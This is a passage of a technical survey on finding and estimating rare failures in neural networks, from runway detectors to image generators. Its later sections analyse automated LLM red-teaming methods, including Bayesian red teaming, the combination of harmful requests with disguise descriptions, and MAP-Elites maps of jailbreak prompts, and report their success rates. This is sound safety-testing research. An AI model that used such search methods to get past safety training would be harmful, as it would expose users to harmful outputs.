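Random sampling supports a weaker conclusion without these smoothness assumptions. If 144 independent random tests find no failure, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that at most about 2% of the space fails, provided that any test inside the failure region would reveal the failure. But 2% of the camera square can hold a disc spanning about 12 degrees of swing, and 2% of a ten-dimensional cube can hold a smaller cube with sides 0.68 times as long. Random tests can show that failures are uncommon under the sampling distribution, but excluding them everywhere requires the certificate.

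### Failures too rare to sample

Even a very small failure rate can matter when people use a model billions of times, and certificates are infeasible for language models. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, therefore studies low-probability estimation instead. The task is to estimate how often a model produces some output on a precisely defined distribution of inputs, even if that output is too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

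*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for this. It uses transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 tokens that the model ranks highest on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4 billion runs, but gave each method only as much compute as about 65,000 runs. If a token's rate is one in 100,000, a random sample of 65,000 inputs has a slightly less than 50% chance of including one where the model ranks that token highest. At a rate of one in a million, the chance is about 6%. If the sample includes no such input, the estimated rate is zero.

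The comparison covered two approaches, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution that favours the target token, then reweights the inputs that produce the token to correct for the change. Activation extrapolation can give an estimate without finding any such input. Its better version runs the model on ordinary inputs, splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 activations into about 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimated probability is the share of these that produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

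Importance sampling did better on this benchmark, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find hits, which is sometimes impossible. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, yet treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability, about 2⁻²⁵⁶. A failure search would reveal nothing here, and a Lipschitz certificate would be useless because neighbouring inputs have completely different hashes.

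Parulekar and Liu (2026) changed the ranking in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that the original comparison first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and extrapolation's estimates were too high.

Their own method searches activation space in stages. It starts with a population of activations sampled from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, moves the copies at random without letting them fall back below the cutoff, and repeats. If a tenth survive each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted the same, this method was more accurate than extrapolation for two of the three models and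 about equal for the third. When underestimates counted for much more, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better error for a safety test. The staged method also depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the model's real activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor match.

All these experiments concern a single output token, which a developer could block. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful answer, in any wording, to a fixed request. It samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweights the answers. This matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*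 (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling to the partly written answers that look most likely to end in the rare event.

Angell and colleagues also measured how many failures go unnoticed when each request is tested only once. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most probable word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Part of the increase could come from the judge, since a false alarm rate of one per 10,000 answers would be enough to flag 63% of the requests. Olmo's lower figure suggests the judge has a lower false alarm rate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. With τ = 0.5, most of these requests would probably count as safe,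 so a map of the failure region would leave them out even though they lead to harmful answers when asked many times.

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks, where it can replace sampling with calculation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes an algorithm that uses a network's weights to approximate the distribution of its activations, layer by layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation, according to the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Its advantage grew as the event whose probability was being estimated became rarer. However, these networks have random weights, and training creates structure that such approximations may miss.

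## Searching over test conditions and generated images

Failure search is easiest when a test point has only a few coordinates and each has a physical meaning. A small change in angle or distance usually changes a camera's image only slightly, and engineers often know which values will be common in use. Moss and colleagues designed Bayesian safety validation for such cases and applied it to a neural network that finds runways in images from an aircraft's camera.

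### Bayesian safety validation

The method needs only a pass-or-fail result for each test and an operating model p(x), which gives the probability of each condition in use. It converts the results to logits and fits a Gaussian process to them as a surrogate. A failure becomes ln((1 − ε)/ε) for some small ε, and a success becomes its negative, so ε = 0.01 gives 4.6 and −4.6. The Gaussian process interpolates between these values, and the logistic function turns its estimates back into failure probabilities. Far from all tests, the estimated logit returns to 0, a failure probability of 0.5, because there is no data there.

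Deterministic verdicts jump at the edge of a failure region. This does less harm here than in a search for the maximum, because a prediction only has to fall on the correct side of 0.5. Some predictions near the edge will be wrong, but further tests there narrow the strip where this happens. Moss and colleagues also chose the Matérn kernel with ν = ½, which suits rough functions. The method still assumes that points close to a failure are likely to fail too, and that each failure region is wide enough for a test to land in it. The kernel has a single length scale for all parameters, so their units determine how much each one counts toward the distance between two points.

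Each round makes three tests. Write μ(x) for the predicted failure probability, s(x) for its uncertainty and t for the number of the round. The tests are:

1. the point with the highest s(x) · p(x)^(1/αt), to explore
2. the point with the highest (μ(x)(1 − μ(x)) + 0.1 s(x)) · p(x)^(1/αt), to refine the boundary
3. a random point from the predicted failure region, where μ(x) + 0.1 s(x) ≥ 0.5, drawn in proportion to p(x).

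The product μ(1 − μ) is largest at μ = 0.5, so rule 2 favours conditions near the predicted boundary. The power 1/αt, where α is a constant, gives common conditions more weight in early rounds. With α = 1, a condition that is 100 times as common as another gets 100 times the weight in round 1, but only 1.6 times in round 10 and 1.05 times in round 100.

After the last round, the method estimates the failure rate by importance sampling. For two parameters it uses a grid of 500 × 500 points and computes

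estimated failure rate = Σ p(xᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ),

where g(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure at xᵢ and 0 otherwise. None of these 250,000 predictions runs the real system, so the estimate can be biased: a failure patch that the surrogate has missed adds nothing to the sum. If repeated tests at one point can give different verdicts, the method uses the real results instead and reweights them to match the operating model.

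Moss and colleagues tried the method on three artificial problems, each with two parameters and a known failure rate. They compared it with four other ways of placing 999 tests, including Sobol sequences and Latin hypercubes, which are standard methods for spreading points evenly. All five used the same Gaussian process and formula to estimate the failure rate. The table shows the relative error of their estimates.

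| Choice of test points | One region, very rare failures | Two square regions | Three smooth regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Even grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Sobol sequence | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Latin hypercube | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| The three rules | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

On the problem with very rare failures, the even grid gave correct labels for 99.3% of the space, but its estimate of the failure rate was still off by 58%. The failure rate depends mostly on the short stretch of boundary closest to the common conditions, where a slight error changes the estimate a lot. The four baselines don't use the operating model to place their tests, so part of the gain probably comes from knowing which conditions are common. That knowledge isn't enough by itself, because plain sampling from the operating model found no failures on the same problem within a budget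 of about 250,000 runs.

Exploration matters most for an accurate estimate. With 90 tests on the two-square problem, rule 1 alone gave an error of 4.4%, although only 4% of its tests found failures. Rule 2 alone found failures in 41% of its tests but gave an error of 94%, because it can keep refining the edge of one square and never find the other. Using all three rules together reduced the error to 3.6%, and 30% of the tests found failures.

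### The runway detector

For the runway detector, each test point combined an angle of descent, from 1 to 7 degrees, with a distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A flight simulator drew the view from the aircraft, and the test was a failure if the network missed the runway. In the operating model, the angle followed a normal distribution with mean 3 degrees and standard deviation 0.5 degrees, and shorter distances had more weight because detection matters more near the runway.

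The search found several separate failure regions. Of its 999 tests, 571 were failures, while plain sampling from the operating model would have produced about 6. The estimated failure rate was 0.58%, and it changed little after just over 400 tests. This is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because it would also stabilize if the surrogate kept missing the same failure region. The true rate is unknown, since Moss and colleagues used plain sampling only on the artificial problems. Measuring a rate of 0.58% with a standard error one tenth as large would take about 17,000 runs of plain sampling.

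The estimated failure rate also depends heavily on the operating model. Suppose the detector failed only on approaches steeper than 4.5 degrees. If the approach angle had a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the failure rate would be 0.13%. At 0.75 degrees it would be 2.3%, or 17 times as high, although the detector and its failure region stay the same. Moss and colleagues suggest learning the operating model from flight data, and flying some of the safe test points to check the simulator. Their search left out roll angle, weather, time of day and other airports. In 2023 they were using the method to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

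### More parameters and other baselines

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) reports that Bayesian optimisation found clusters of dangerous traffic situations with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid. Random sampling is a more demanding baseline because it doesn't get easier to beat with every added parameter, as a full grid does.

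*Where World Models Break* (2026) compares random search with two guided methods for finding failures in a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. The task was to push a T-shaped block, and each search could test 64 of 12,016 valid inputs. Random search found a failure above a fixed threshold in 10.9% of runs, GP-UCB in 40.6%, and the new method BASIN-LENS in 54.7%. By the reasoning behind the 3/p rule, the result for random search implies that about 0.18% of the inputs, or roughly 22, fail. Random search would need about 290 tests to match GP-UCB and 440 to match BASIN-LENS, so guidance reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 4.5 to 7. The paper also checks whether each failure recurs with other random seeds and whether slightly changed inputs fail too. The second check directly tests the assumption that neighbouring points behave alike.

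Guiding the search with a surrogate model does not always help. On a robot-grasping task in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), it did about as well as random sampling. Tests were scored only as pass or fail, so the surrogate depended heavily on the few failures among the initial tests. The failures formed two main groups, one with the camera to the right of its usual position and one with the camera to the left.

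For image classifiers, the decision margin is an easily obtained graded score. It measures how far the correct answer is ahead of its nearest rival, so it falls before the prediction becomes wrong. *MAPS* (2026) varies nine scene parameters for three-dimensional objects and fits linear and polynomial regressions that predict the margin from them. The accuracy of these regressions varies between classifiers and objects, so a surrogate that works for one may not work for another. An evolutionary search also found scene settings at which a classifier recognises the object for all but 5 of 2,618 objects. Errors on these objects therefore depend largely on the viewing conditions.

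The number of failures found can be a misleading measure of a search method. Sagar and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation for photographs. The agent found 153 failures of the classifier ResNet50, compared with 22 for random search, but the entropy of its choices was 5.9 bits, the same as choosing evenly among about 59 combinations. Part of the higher count may therefore come from repeating combinations that had already caused failures. A tester could also try all 125 combinations. In larger spaces, Sagar and colleagues found that Bayesian optimisation tended to get stuck in local optima.

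### Changes to pixels

A photograph has far more coordinates than a camera setting, so searches over pixels usually start by reducing the number of dimensions. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019) looked for small changes that make a classifier misread handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. They searched a coarser grid of changes and applied each value to a whole block of pixels, which assumes that neighbouring pixels can usefully change together.

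One experiment on images of digits compared searches in 9, 16, 64, 100, 256 and 784 dimensions. Searches on reduced grids succeeded more often than searches in the full 784 dimensions, but the success rate dropped again at 9. A coarse grid is easier to search, but it may no longer contain a change that causes a failure. Each pixel could change by up to a fifth of the brightness range, in a pattern that a camera is very unlikely to produce by chance. The experiment predates the longer length scales that made Bayesian optimisation practical in hundreds of dimensions, so a current method might have a smaller drop in success at 784. On larger photographs, the method tested did best with budgets below 200 queries, while two rival methods overtook it above 1,000.

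Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, also use a coarse grid, but place it only over the parts of the image that most influence the prediction. Their method, BayesWarp, uses one grid cell for MNIST, 2 × 2 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 4 × 4 for the larger ones of ImageNet. It fits a Gaussian process to a graded score based on the classifier's confidence, and makes up to 10,000 changes to each starting image. A failure is any change in the prediction, which isn't always an error because altering the image enough can make its original label wrong.

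To measure how much guidance helps, Duan and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with random changes in the same region. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the number of failures fell from 5,604 to 280, and the share of starting images with at least one failure fell from 100% to 5%. However, the random counts may not be independent measurements, which would weaken this evidence for guided search. For all six classifiers, the random version's failure count is one twentieth of the full method's, up to rounding, and six separate experiments would almost never produce this.

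The MNIST results are also hard to explain. With a single grid cell, 10,000 random draws would densely cover the range of possible changes, so random search should find a failure for about as many starting images as a guided search. But for one of the two digit classifiers, random changes reportedly found failures for 3% of starting images, while the full BayesWarp method found them for 47%. BayesWarp also adds random noise to individual pixels whenever progress stalls, which could account for part of the gap. Until someone repeats the comparison, it provides little evidence that guidance beats random search here.

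Of BayesWarp's failures, 71% scored at least 0.8 for similarity to their starting image, on an automatic measure with a maximum of 1. An image can score this high and still contain a smooth patch of altered brightness that would never appear in a real photograph. Such images may still be useful for training. ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary test images rose by 0.74 percentage points after Duan and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 of them.

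### Failure regions around single latents

Researchers can also search the latent space of an image generator. A diffusion model starts from a latent, a long vector of random numbers, and turns it step by step into a picture meant to match a text prompt. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) looked for latents that make the generator distort the picture or leave out the object named in the prompt. They used gradients to determine how to change a latent, and a group of image classifiers to detect failures. Human reviewers confirmed 81% of the failures found for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and most of the rest were classifier errors.

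To find out how far a failure extends, Liu and colleagues widened the range of each coordinate around a failing latent until the picture recovered or the latent stopped resembling a random draw. Around each latent that gave a distorted picture, they found a connected region whose samples all had similar distortions. Neighbouring points did behave alike there, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. For pictures that lacked the named object, they also compared the size of the failure regions with the failure rate for random latents:

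| Generator | Normalised region size | Failure rate for random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.024 | 2.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.037 | 9.2% |
| GLIDE | 0.060 | 50.5% |

These rates cover five kinds of object, such as umbrellas and unicycles, that Liu and colleagues picked because the generators often failed on them. The generators date from 2021 and 2022, and much better ones have since replaced them. Generators with larger failure regions failed more often, but three generators are too few to establish a rule. If the size is an average width per coordinate, as the widening procedure suggests, then a single region in a space with thousands of dimensions contains almost none of the probability. The random failures must then come from very many regions, or from regions that extend much further in some directions than the procedure could measure.

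At these rates, random sampling is a strong baseline. About 110 random pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and every failure found this way can occur in normal use. The latents from the gradient search are less certain to be realistic. Only 13% of those for Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed statistical checks for a normal distribution, compared with 75% for a standard gradient method. But the checks ignore the order of the numbers in a latent, so a latent that passes would still pass if its numbers were sorted from lowest to highest, an order that a random draw would almost never produce.

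### Conditions described in words

A generator can also supply test pictures for another model. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a dog. They combined weather, place, time of day, viewpoint and the dog's color into 1,032 possible conditions, and used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 usable pictures for each. The classifier was over 99% accurate on ordinary test photographs, but 66% accurate on generated pictures of blue dogs seen from behind on a foggy night in the mountains.

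Le Coz and colleagues generated images for all 1,032 combinations of attribute values, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. They stored the results so they could replay different searches and compare each with the full set. Their version of Bayesian optimisation found all of the worst 10% of combinations after 300 to 400 tests, while testing in random order would need nearly all 1,032. A genetic algorithm was second best. Combinatorial testing, which picks a small set of combinations that covers every pair or triple of attribute values, was barely better than random choice.

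This search's surrogate is a linear regression in which each attribute value raises or lowers the predicted accuracy by a fixed amount, so one poor result for a blue dog lowers the prediction for every other blue dog. It doesn't use distance between attribute values, because "beach" is no nearer to "forest" than to "city". The search worked well because the attributes' effects on the classifier's accuracy were close to additive. Le Coz and colleagues warn that it could miss a combination that is difficult for reasons specific to that combination.

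Some of the pictures were also unrealistic. An automatic filter removed pictures that didn't match their description, and for some combinations the generator had to produce hundreds to get 50 that passed. But nearly all the pictures of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night still looked like cartoons, while the same description with snow gave realistic ones. If the classifier does badly on the rainy pictures, the cause may be the cartoon style rather than the rain.

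## Searching over text by way of embeddings and behaviour scores

Text has no natural coordinates, such as the angle of a camera, so a tester must first give each text a position in a continuous space. Testers usually do this with a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding of several hundred numbers and places texts with similar meanings close together. Alternatively, a language model can rate each text on a few named traits, and the ratings serve as coordinates. Researchers have used both methods for red teaming, which means looking for inputs that make a model behave badly.

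### Turning a vector back into text

An encoder turns text into vectors but not vectors back into text, so an optimiser that searches embedding space may return a vector that no text produces. Suppose an encoder scales all its embeddings to length 1, as many do, and the optimiser proposes the midpoint between two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.2. The midpoint has length 0.77, so it can't be the embedding of any text. Rescaling it to length 1 corrects the length, but there may still be no text with that embedding.

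A decoder, a second network that generates text from a given vector, can only produce text whose embedding is close to that vector. If the embedding is a distance δ away, the Lipschitz condition allows the surrogate's prediction to be off by a further Lδ. The tester can keep the data correct by embedding the new text and recording the result at its true position, but the search then no longer controls where it tests. If the decoder never produces text whose embedding falls in some region, that region stays untested, however high its acquisition value.

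Searching a fixed pool of texts avoids having to decode embeddings back into text, because every candidate is already a text. The tester first collects the texts and embeds each one, and the search then chooses only among them.

### Bayesian red teaming

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, built such pools from dialogue datasets and from sentences written by language models. The pools for their chatbot tests held between 63,000 and a million texts. A classifier scored each exchange from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a failure. Their method, Bayesian red teaming, starts with random texts from the pool. It fits a Gaussian process to the texts' embeddings and scores, then uses the fitted model to choose the next batch.

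The aim was to find many different failures, so the search maximises

f(u) − λ · (overlap of u with the failures found so far),

where f(u) is the classifier's score for text u, and the overlap measures shared words and word pairs. The tester can compute the overlap exactly without running the chatbot, so the Gaussian process has to predict only f. The method adjusts λ during the search to keep the failures diverse. Since the penalty counts words, two sentences with the same meaning and different wording still pass as diverse.

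The acquisition function is expected improvement, except that earlier test scores above 0 count as 0 in the comparison. Suppose the search has found a failure with a score of 0.9, and a new text has an estimated score of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ordinary expected improvement would be practically zero. With the change it is about 0.3, ignoring the overlap penalty, so the search can move on to milder failures elsewhere.

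An edit-based variant also tests texts outside the pool, which it creates by replacing a few words in a pool text. It uses two Gaussian processes. One predicts the highest score that edits of each pool text could reach, and these predictions determine which text to edit. The other predicts the score of each edited version. A language model suggests the replacement words, so this variant needs no decoder either.

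The table shows the percentage of 20,000 queries that made BlenderBot-3B, an early open chatbot, fail. "Most offensive first" tests the pool texts that the classifier rates as most offensive, without using any results.

| Pool | Texts | Random | Most offensive first | Embeddings | Embeddings and offensiveness | Edit-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 39.1 |
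| Written by OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 52.5 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 41.3 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 |

The search on embeddings did better than random choice on every pool, but on three of the five it did worse than sorting the texts by offensiveness. Adding the offensiveness rating to the embedding gave the best result from unedited texts, though on the last three pools it was at most 0.7 points better than sorting. Sorting requires the classifier to rate the whole pool, which takes little compute compared with running a large chatbot.

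The search on embeddings found most of the failures in some of these pools. If 1.1% of random ConvAI2 texts fail, the pool contains about 1,300 failures, so no method could exceed a 6.4% failure rate with 20,000 queries. The search found about 860 of them, or two thirds. For Empathetic Dialogues it found almost 80%. Much of the gain from editing may therefore come from having more failures to find, rather than from a better choice of tests.

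The classifier scores the user's text together with the reply, so an offensive input can raise the score by itself. When Lee and colleagues removed all offensive inputs to check for this, the success rate of the edit-based variant with offensiveness ratings fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on the Bloom pool and from 45.0% to 21.2% on ConvAI2. The variant still had a large advantage over random choice, which found failures in less than 1% of queries on both filtered pools.

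The embedding search raised the failure rate of two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, using 5,000 queries each, from 35.5% to 76.3% for one and from 10.7% to 40.4% for the other. All these systems are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

If a search of 20,000 texts finds no failures, that supports a claim about the pool, and about users only if they write similar texts. If no text in the pool resembles the requests that cause failures, the search never tests the surrogate's predictions near those requests. Editing a few words extends the search slightly beyond each pool text, but it won't turn a remark about the weather into a long technical request.

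### Choosing which texts to combine

The pool of test points can be much larger if each point is a combination of texts. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, used a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 descriptions of ways to disguise a request. Pairing one request with one description gives about 670 million combinations. A language model turns the chosen combination into a message for the tested model, and a judge labels the reply as safe or unsafe.

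The bandit learner chooses the combination but not the final wording. Its features are the embeddings of the two texts, each compressed from 768 numbers to 10, so each test point has 20 coordinates. A neural network with 2,201 weights predicts the judge's verdict from these coordinates. For every test, the method draws 500 random combinations and samples a score for each from a normal distribution. The mean is the network's prediction, and the variance is larger where the network has had little relevant training. The method then sends the combination with the highest score to the tested model. This rule, called Thompson sampling, explores through random draws, whereas GP-UCB adds a fixed margin for uncertainty.

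Scoring 500 random combinations out of 670 million gives a 99% chance of including one from the best 1%. Scoring 1,000 or 1,500 did not help. The method blocks combinations that have already caused a failure, so the learner has to find new ones.

The main baseline chose combinations at random. The next table gives the number of failures in 10,000 tests, with the number of different requests they came from in brackets.

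| Tested model | Random | Learner set to explore | Learner set to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

For Llama-3-70B, the exploiting learner found five times as many failures as random choice, but from only 22% more requests. The exploring learner found a third as many failures from a wider range of requests, which is more useful for finding where the model is weak. The same judge, Llama Guard 2, was used to train the learner and count the failures, so some of the gain could come from learning where this judge raises false alarms.

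Zymet and colleagues also used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with a different judge. The learner found a failure for 93.4% of 400 requests to Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for the best published rival. But it had up to 150 attempts per request, and a method that succeeds on only 2% of independent attempts would reach 95% with that many. The comparison has no random-choice baseline, so how much the learning contributed is unclear.

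The learner improved faster with embeddings from an encoder trained to place similar sentences together than with those from BERT, an older language model without that training. It also improved faster when each embedding had 10 numbers instead of 50. With such embeddings, results for one combination help to predict results for similar ones. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses among ten fixed styles, and a result for one style gives no information about the other nine.

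### Maps with two behaviour coordinates

A search over 20 or 768 coordinates produces a list of failures that can't be drawn as a map. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) instead place each prompt in a square, using two scores assigned by a language model. The first is how indirectly the prompt makes its request, from 0 for a plain question to 1 for a metaphor or hypothetical case. The second is how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an administrator or expert.

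The search method is MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for a good solution of every kind instead of a single best one. It divides the square into 25 × 25 = 625 cells and keeps an archive with at most one prompt per cell. The search begins with 100 prompts. In each of the next 15,000 steps, it takes a prompt from the archive, changes it, runs the tested model on the new prompt and finds that prompt's cell. It stores the new prompt if the cell is empty or holds a prompt with a lower score. Half of the changes try to move the prompt along one of the two axes. A tenth average two embeddings and decode the result into text. The paper names no decoder, so it is unclear how close these texts come to the intended positions.

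Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate each answer for ten kinds of harm, and the failure score is the highest of the ten ratings.

| Tested model | Filled cells | Cells above 0.5 | Mean score of filled cells | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Llama-3-8B failed almost everywhere the search tested. On the GPT-OSS-20B map, failures cluster where prompts are direct and claim little or moderate authority, but some cells among them are safe. The GPT-5-Mini map has no cell above 0.5. Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form extended regions, which they call attraction basins, and that each model's map has a different shape.

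With the same budget on Llama-3-8B, random prompts filled 33 cells. PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts for another, filled 384. That was almost as many as MAP-Elites, but only 291 of PAIR's cells scored above 0.5. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells to MAP-Elites' 227 but found half as many failing ones. The archive therefore helped to find failures of many kinds, but it did not always help to fill more cells.

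On Llama-3-8B, 94% of the cells that MAP-Elites filled were failing, only slightly more than the 91% for random prompts. This suggests that the model was easy to break and that the search mostly added variety.

Two of the reported comparisons are hard to interpret. A gradient-based baseline is reported to have found 173 failing cells on Llama-3-8B but filled only 7.2% of the grid, or 45 cells. In the other, Munshi and colleagues replaced the failure score with a toxicity classifier, and the mean score fell to 78.0% of its original value for each of the three models. Separate experiments are unlikely to agree so closely, so these figures may have been calculated rather than measured in new runs.

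### What the maps leave out

The archive keeps only the highest score in each cell, which can hide large differences in failure rate. On Llama-3-8B, about 15,100 tests fell into 394 cells, an average of 38 per cell. Suppose 10% of the prompts in one cell cause a failure and 50% of those in the next cell do. With 38 independent tests in each, the first cell has a 98% chance of showing a failure and the second is practically certain to show one. The map would colour both the same, so the surface would look smooth even though the failure rate changes by a factor of five.

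For the same reason, the mean of 0.93 reflects only the worst answers found and is a poor measure of how often the model fails. It also depends on how many tests each cell received, because more tests give more chances of a high score. A tester could separate the model's behaviour from the amount of testing by drawing the same number of prompts in every cell and mapping the average score.

The coordinates describe only part of a prompt. Two prompts that are equally direct and claim equal authority land in the same cell, even if one asks about medicines and the other about malware. A cell therefore contains prompts with many different failure probabilities, unlike a camera setting for the robot arm, which determines the failure probability. This means a safe prompt doesn't show that its neighbours on the map are safe.

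Errors by the language model that assigns the coordinates add to this. A cell is 0.04 wide, so an error of 0.05 moves a prompt into a different cell. All three maps have horizontal bands where the score changes abruptly with claimed authority. Munshi and colleagues suggest that the bands appear because the tested models have thresholds for recognising authority. The bands could also arise because the language model that assigns the coordinates uses some numbers more often than others. Rows with rarely used numbers would then receive fewer tests and tend to have lower maximum scores. Repeating the ratings with a second model would help distinguish these explanations.

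Other quality-diversity searches don't use numerical ratings. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels its cells by strategy and encoding, and *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by text similarity, without a grid. These cells and groups are easier to check than numerical ratings, but they have no distances along two axes, so they can't support a claim about a continuous surface.

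GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of 0.50 may be a real limit on the model's behaviour, since MAP-Elites, PAIR and a third method all stopped there, but it may also partly reflect how the score is calculated. For each kind of harm, the judges give a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a confidence score. If the failure score were the average of the two, and one of them stayed at 0 for every answer, the failure score could not exceed 0.50. The gradient-based baseline also peaked at exactly 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, even though random prompts reached 0.97 and three other methods reached 1.00 on that model. The separate verdicts and confidence scores would show whether the calculation contributed to the ceiling.

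The ceiling also makes the result sensitive to the threshold. Munshi and colleagues count a cell as failing if its score is above 0.5. If a score of exactly 0.5 also counted, every cell at the ceiling would be failing, and there are probably many such cells because the mean is 0.47.

Even a correct archive gives no guarantee about the worst failure. Shihab and Afrin (2026) note in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* that the highest score found in a cell is only a lower bound on the worst prompt there. They also prove that the share of cells covered doesn't limit how severe the worst remaining cell can be. On an artificial map of 576 cells with a highest score of 1, they repaired every cell the search had reached, which was 96% of them, and the worst remaining cell still scored 0.62. A worst-case guarantee needs the Lipschitz certificate, with distances that capture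 everything about a prompt that affects the score, and two coordinates are too few for that.

### A Lipschitz argument about input defences

In *The Defense Trilemma*, largely the same researchers (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) argue that a certain kind of defence must fail. The defence is a function D that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. D leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.

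Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the failure score rises through the threshold τ = 0.5 at position 0.6. A continuous defence D that leaves all safe prompts unchanged must leave the prompts at 0.59, 0.599 and 0.5999 unchanged. By continuity it must also leave the prompt at 0.6 unchanged, so that prompt still scores 0.5. The same holds in any connected space that contains both safe and unsafe prompts, because the fixed points of D form a closed set, and a closed set that contains all safe prompts also contains prompts on their boundary.

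Call one such boundary point z. If f has Lipschitz constant L, and D stretches distances by at most a factor K, then for every prompt x

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · d(x, z).

Close to z, the defence can't lower the score far below the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs by computer, so any doubt is about the assumptions and the numbers.

To test the theory, Bhatt and colleagues used MAP-Elites to make a new map of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 82 filled cells. They measured L = 23.63 on this map and K = 1.05 for a continuous defence. If both coordinates run from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.5, the bound falls to zero at a distance of about 0.02 from z. Neighbouring cells are 0.04 apart, and at that distance the bound is about −0.5. Since no score can be negative, the bound gives no information about any cell except the one that contains z.

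The theorem's assumptions exclude most defences in use. Bhatt and colleagues state that it doesn't cover safety training, blocklists, output filters, or classifiers that reject prompts. Texts are also separate points, and every function on a set of separate points is continuous. Bhatt and colleagues correctly reply that a continuous surface can be drawn through any finite set of scores, but a real defence has to handle only the texts, not the points between them. They also prove that, for finite sets, a defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe must map some different prompts to the same rewrite, as a defence does when it replaces every harmful request with one harmless sentence.

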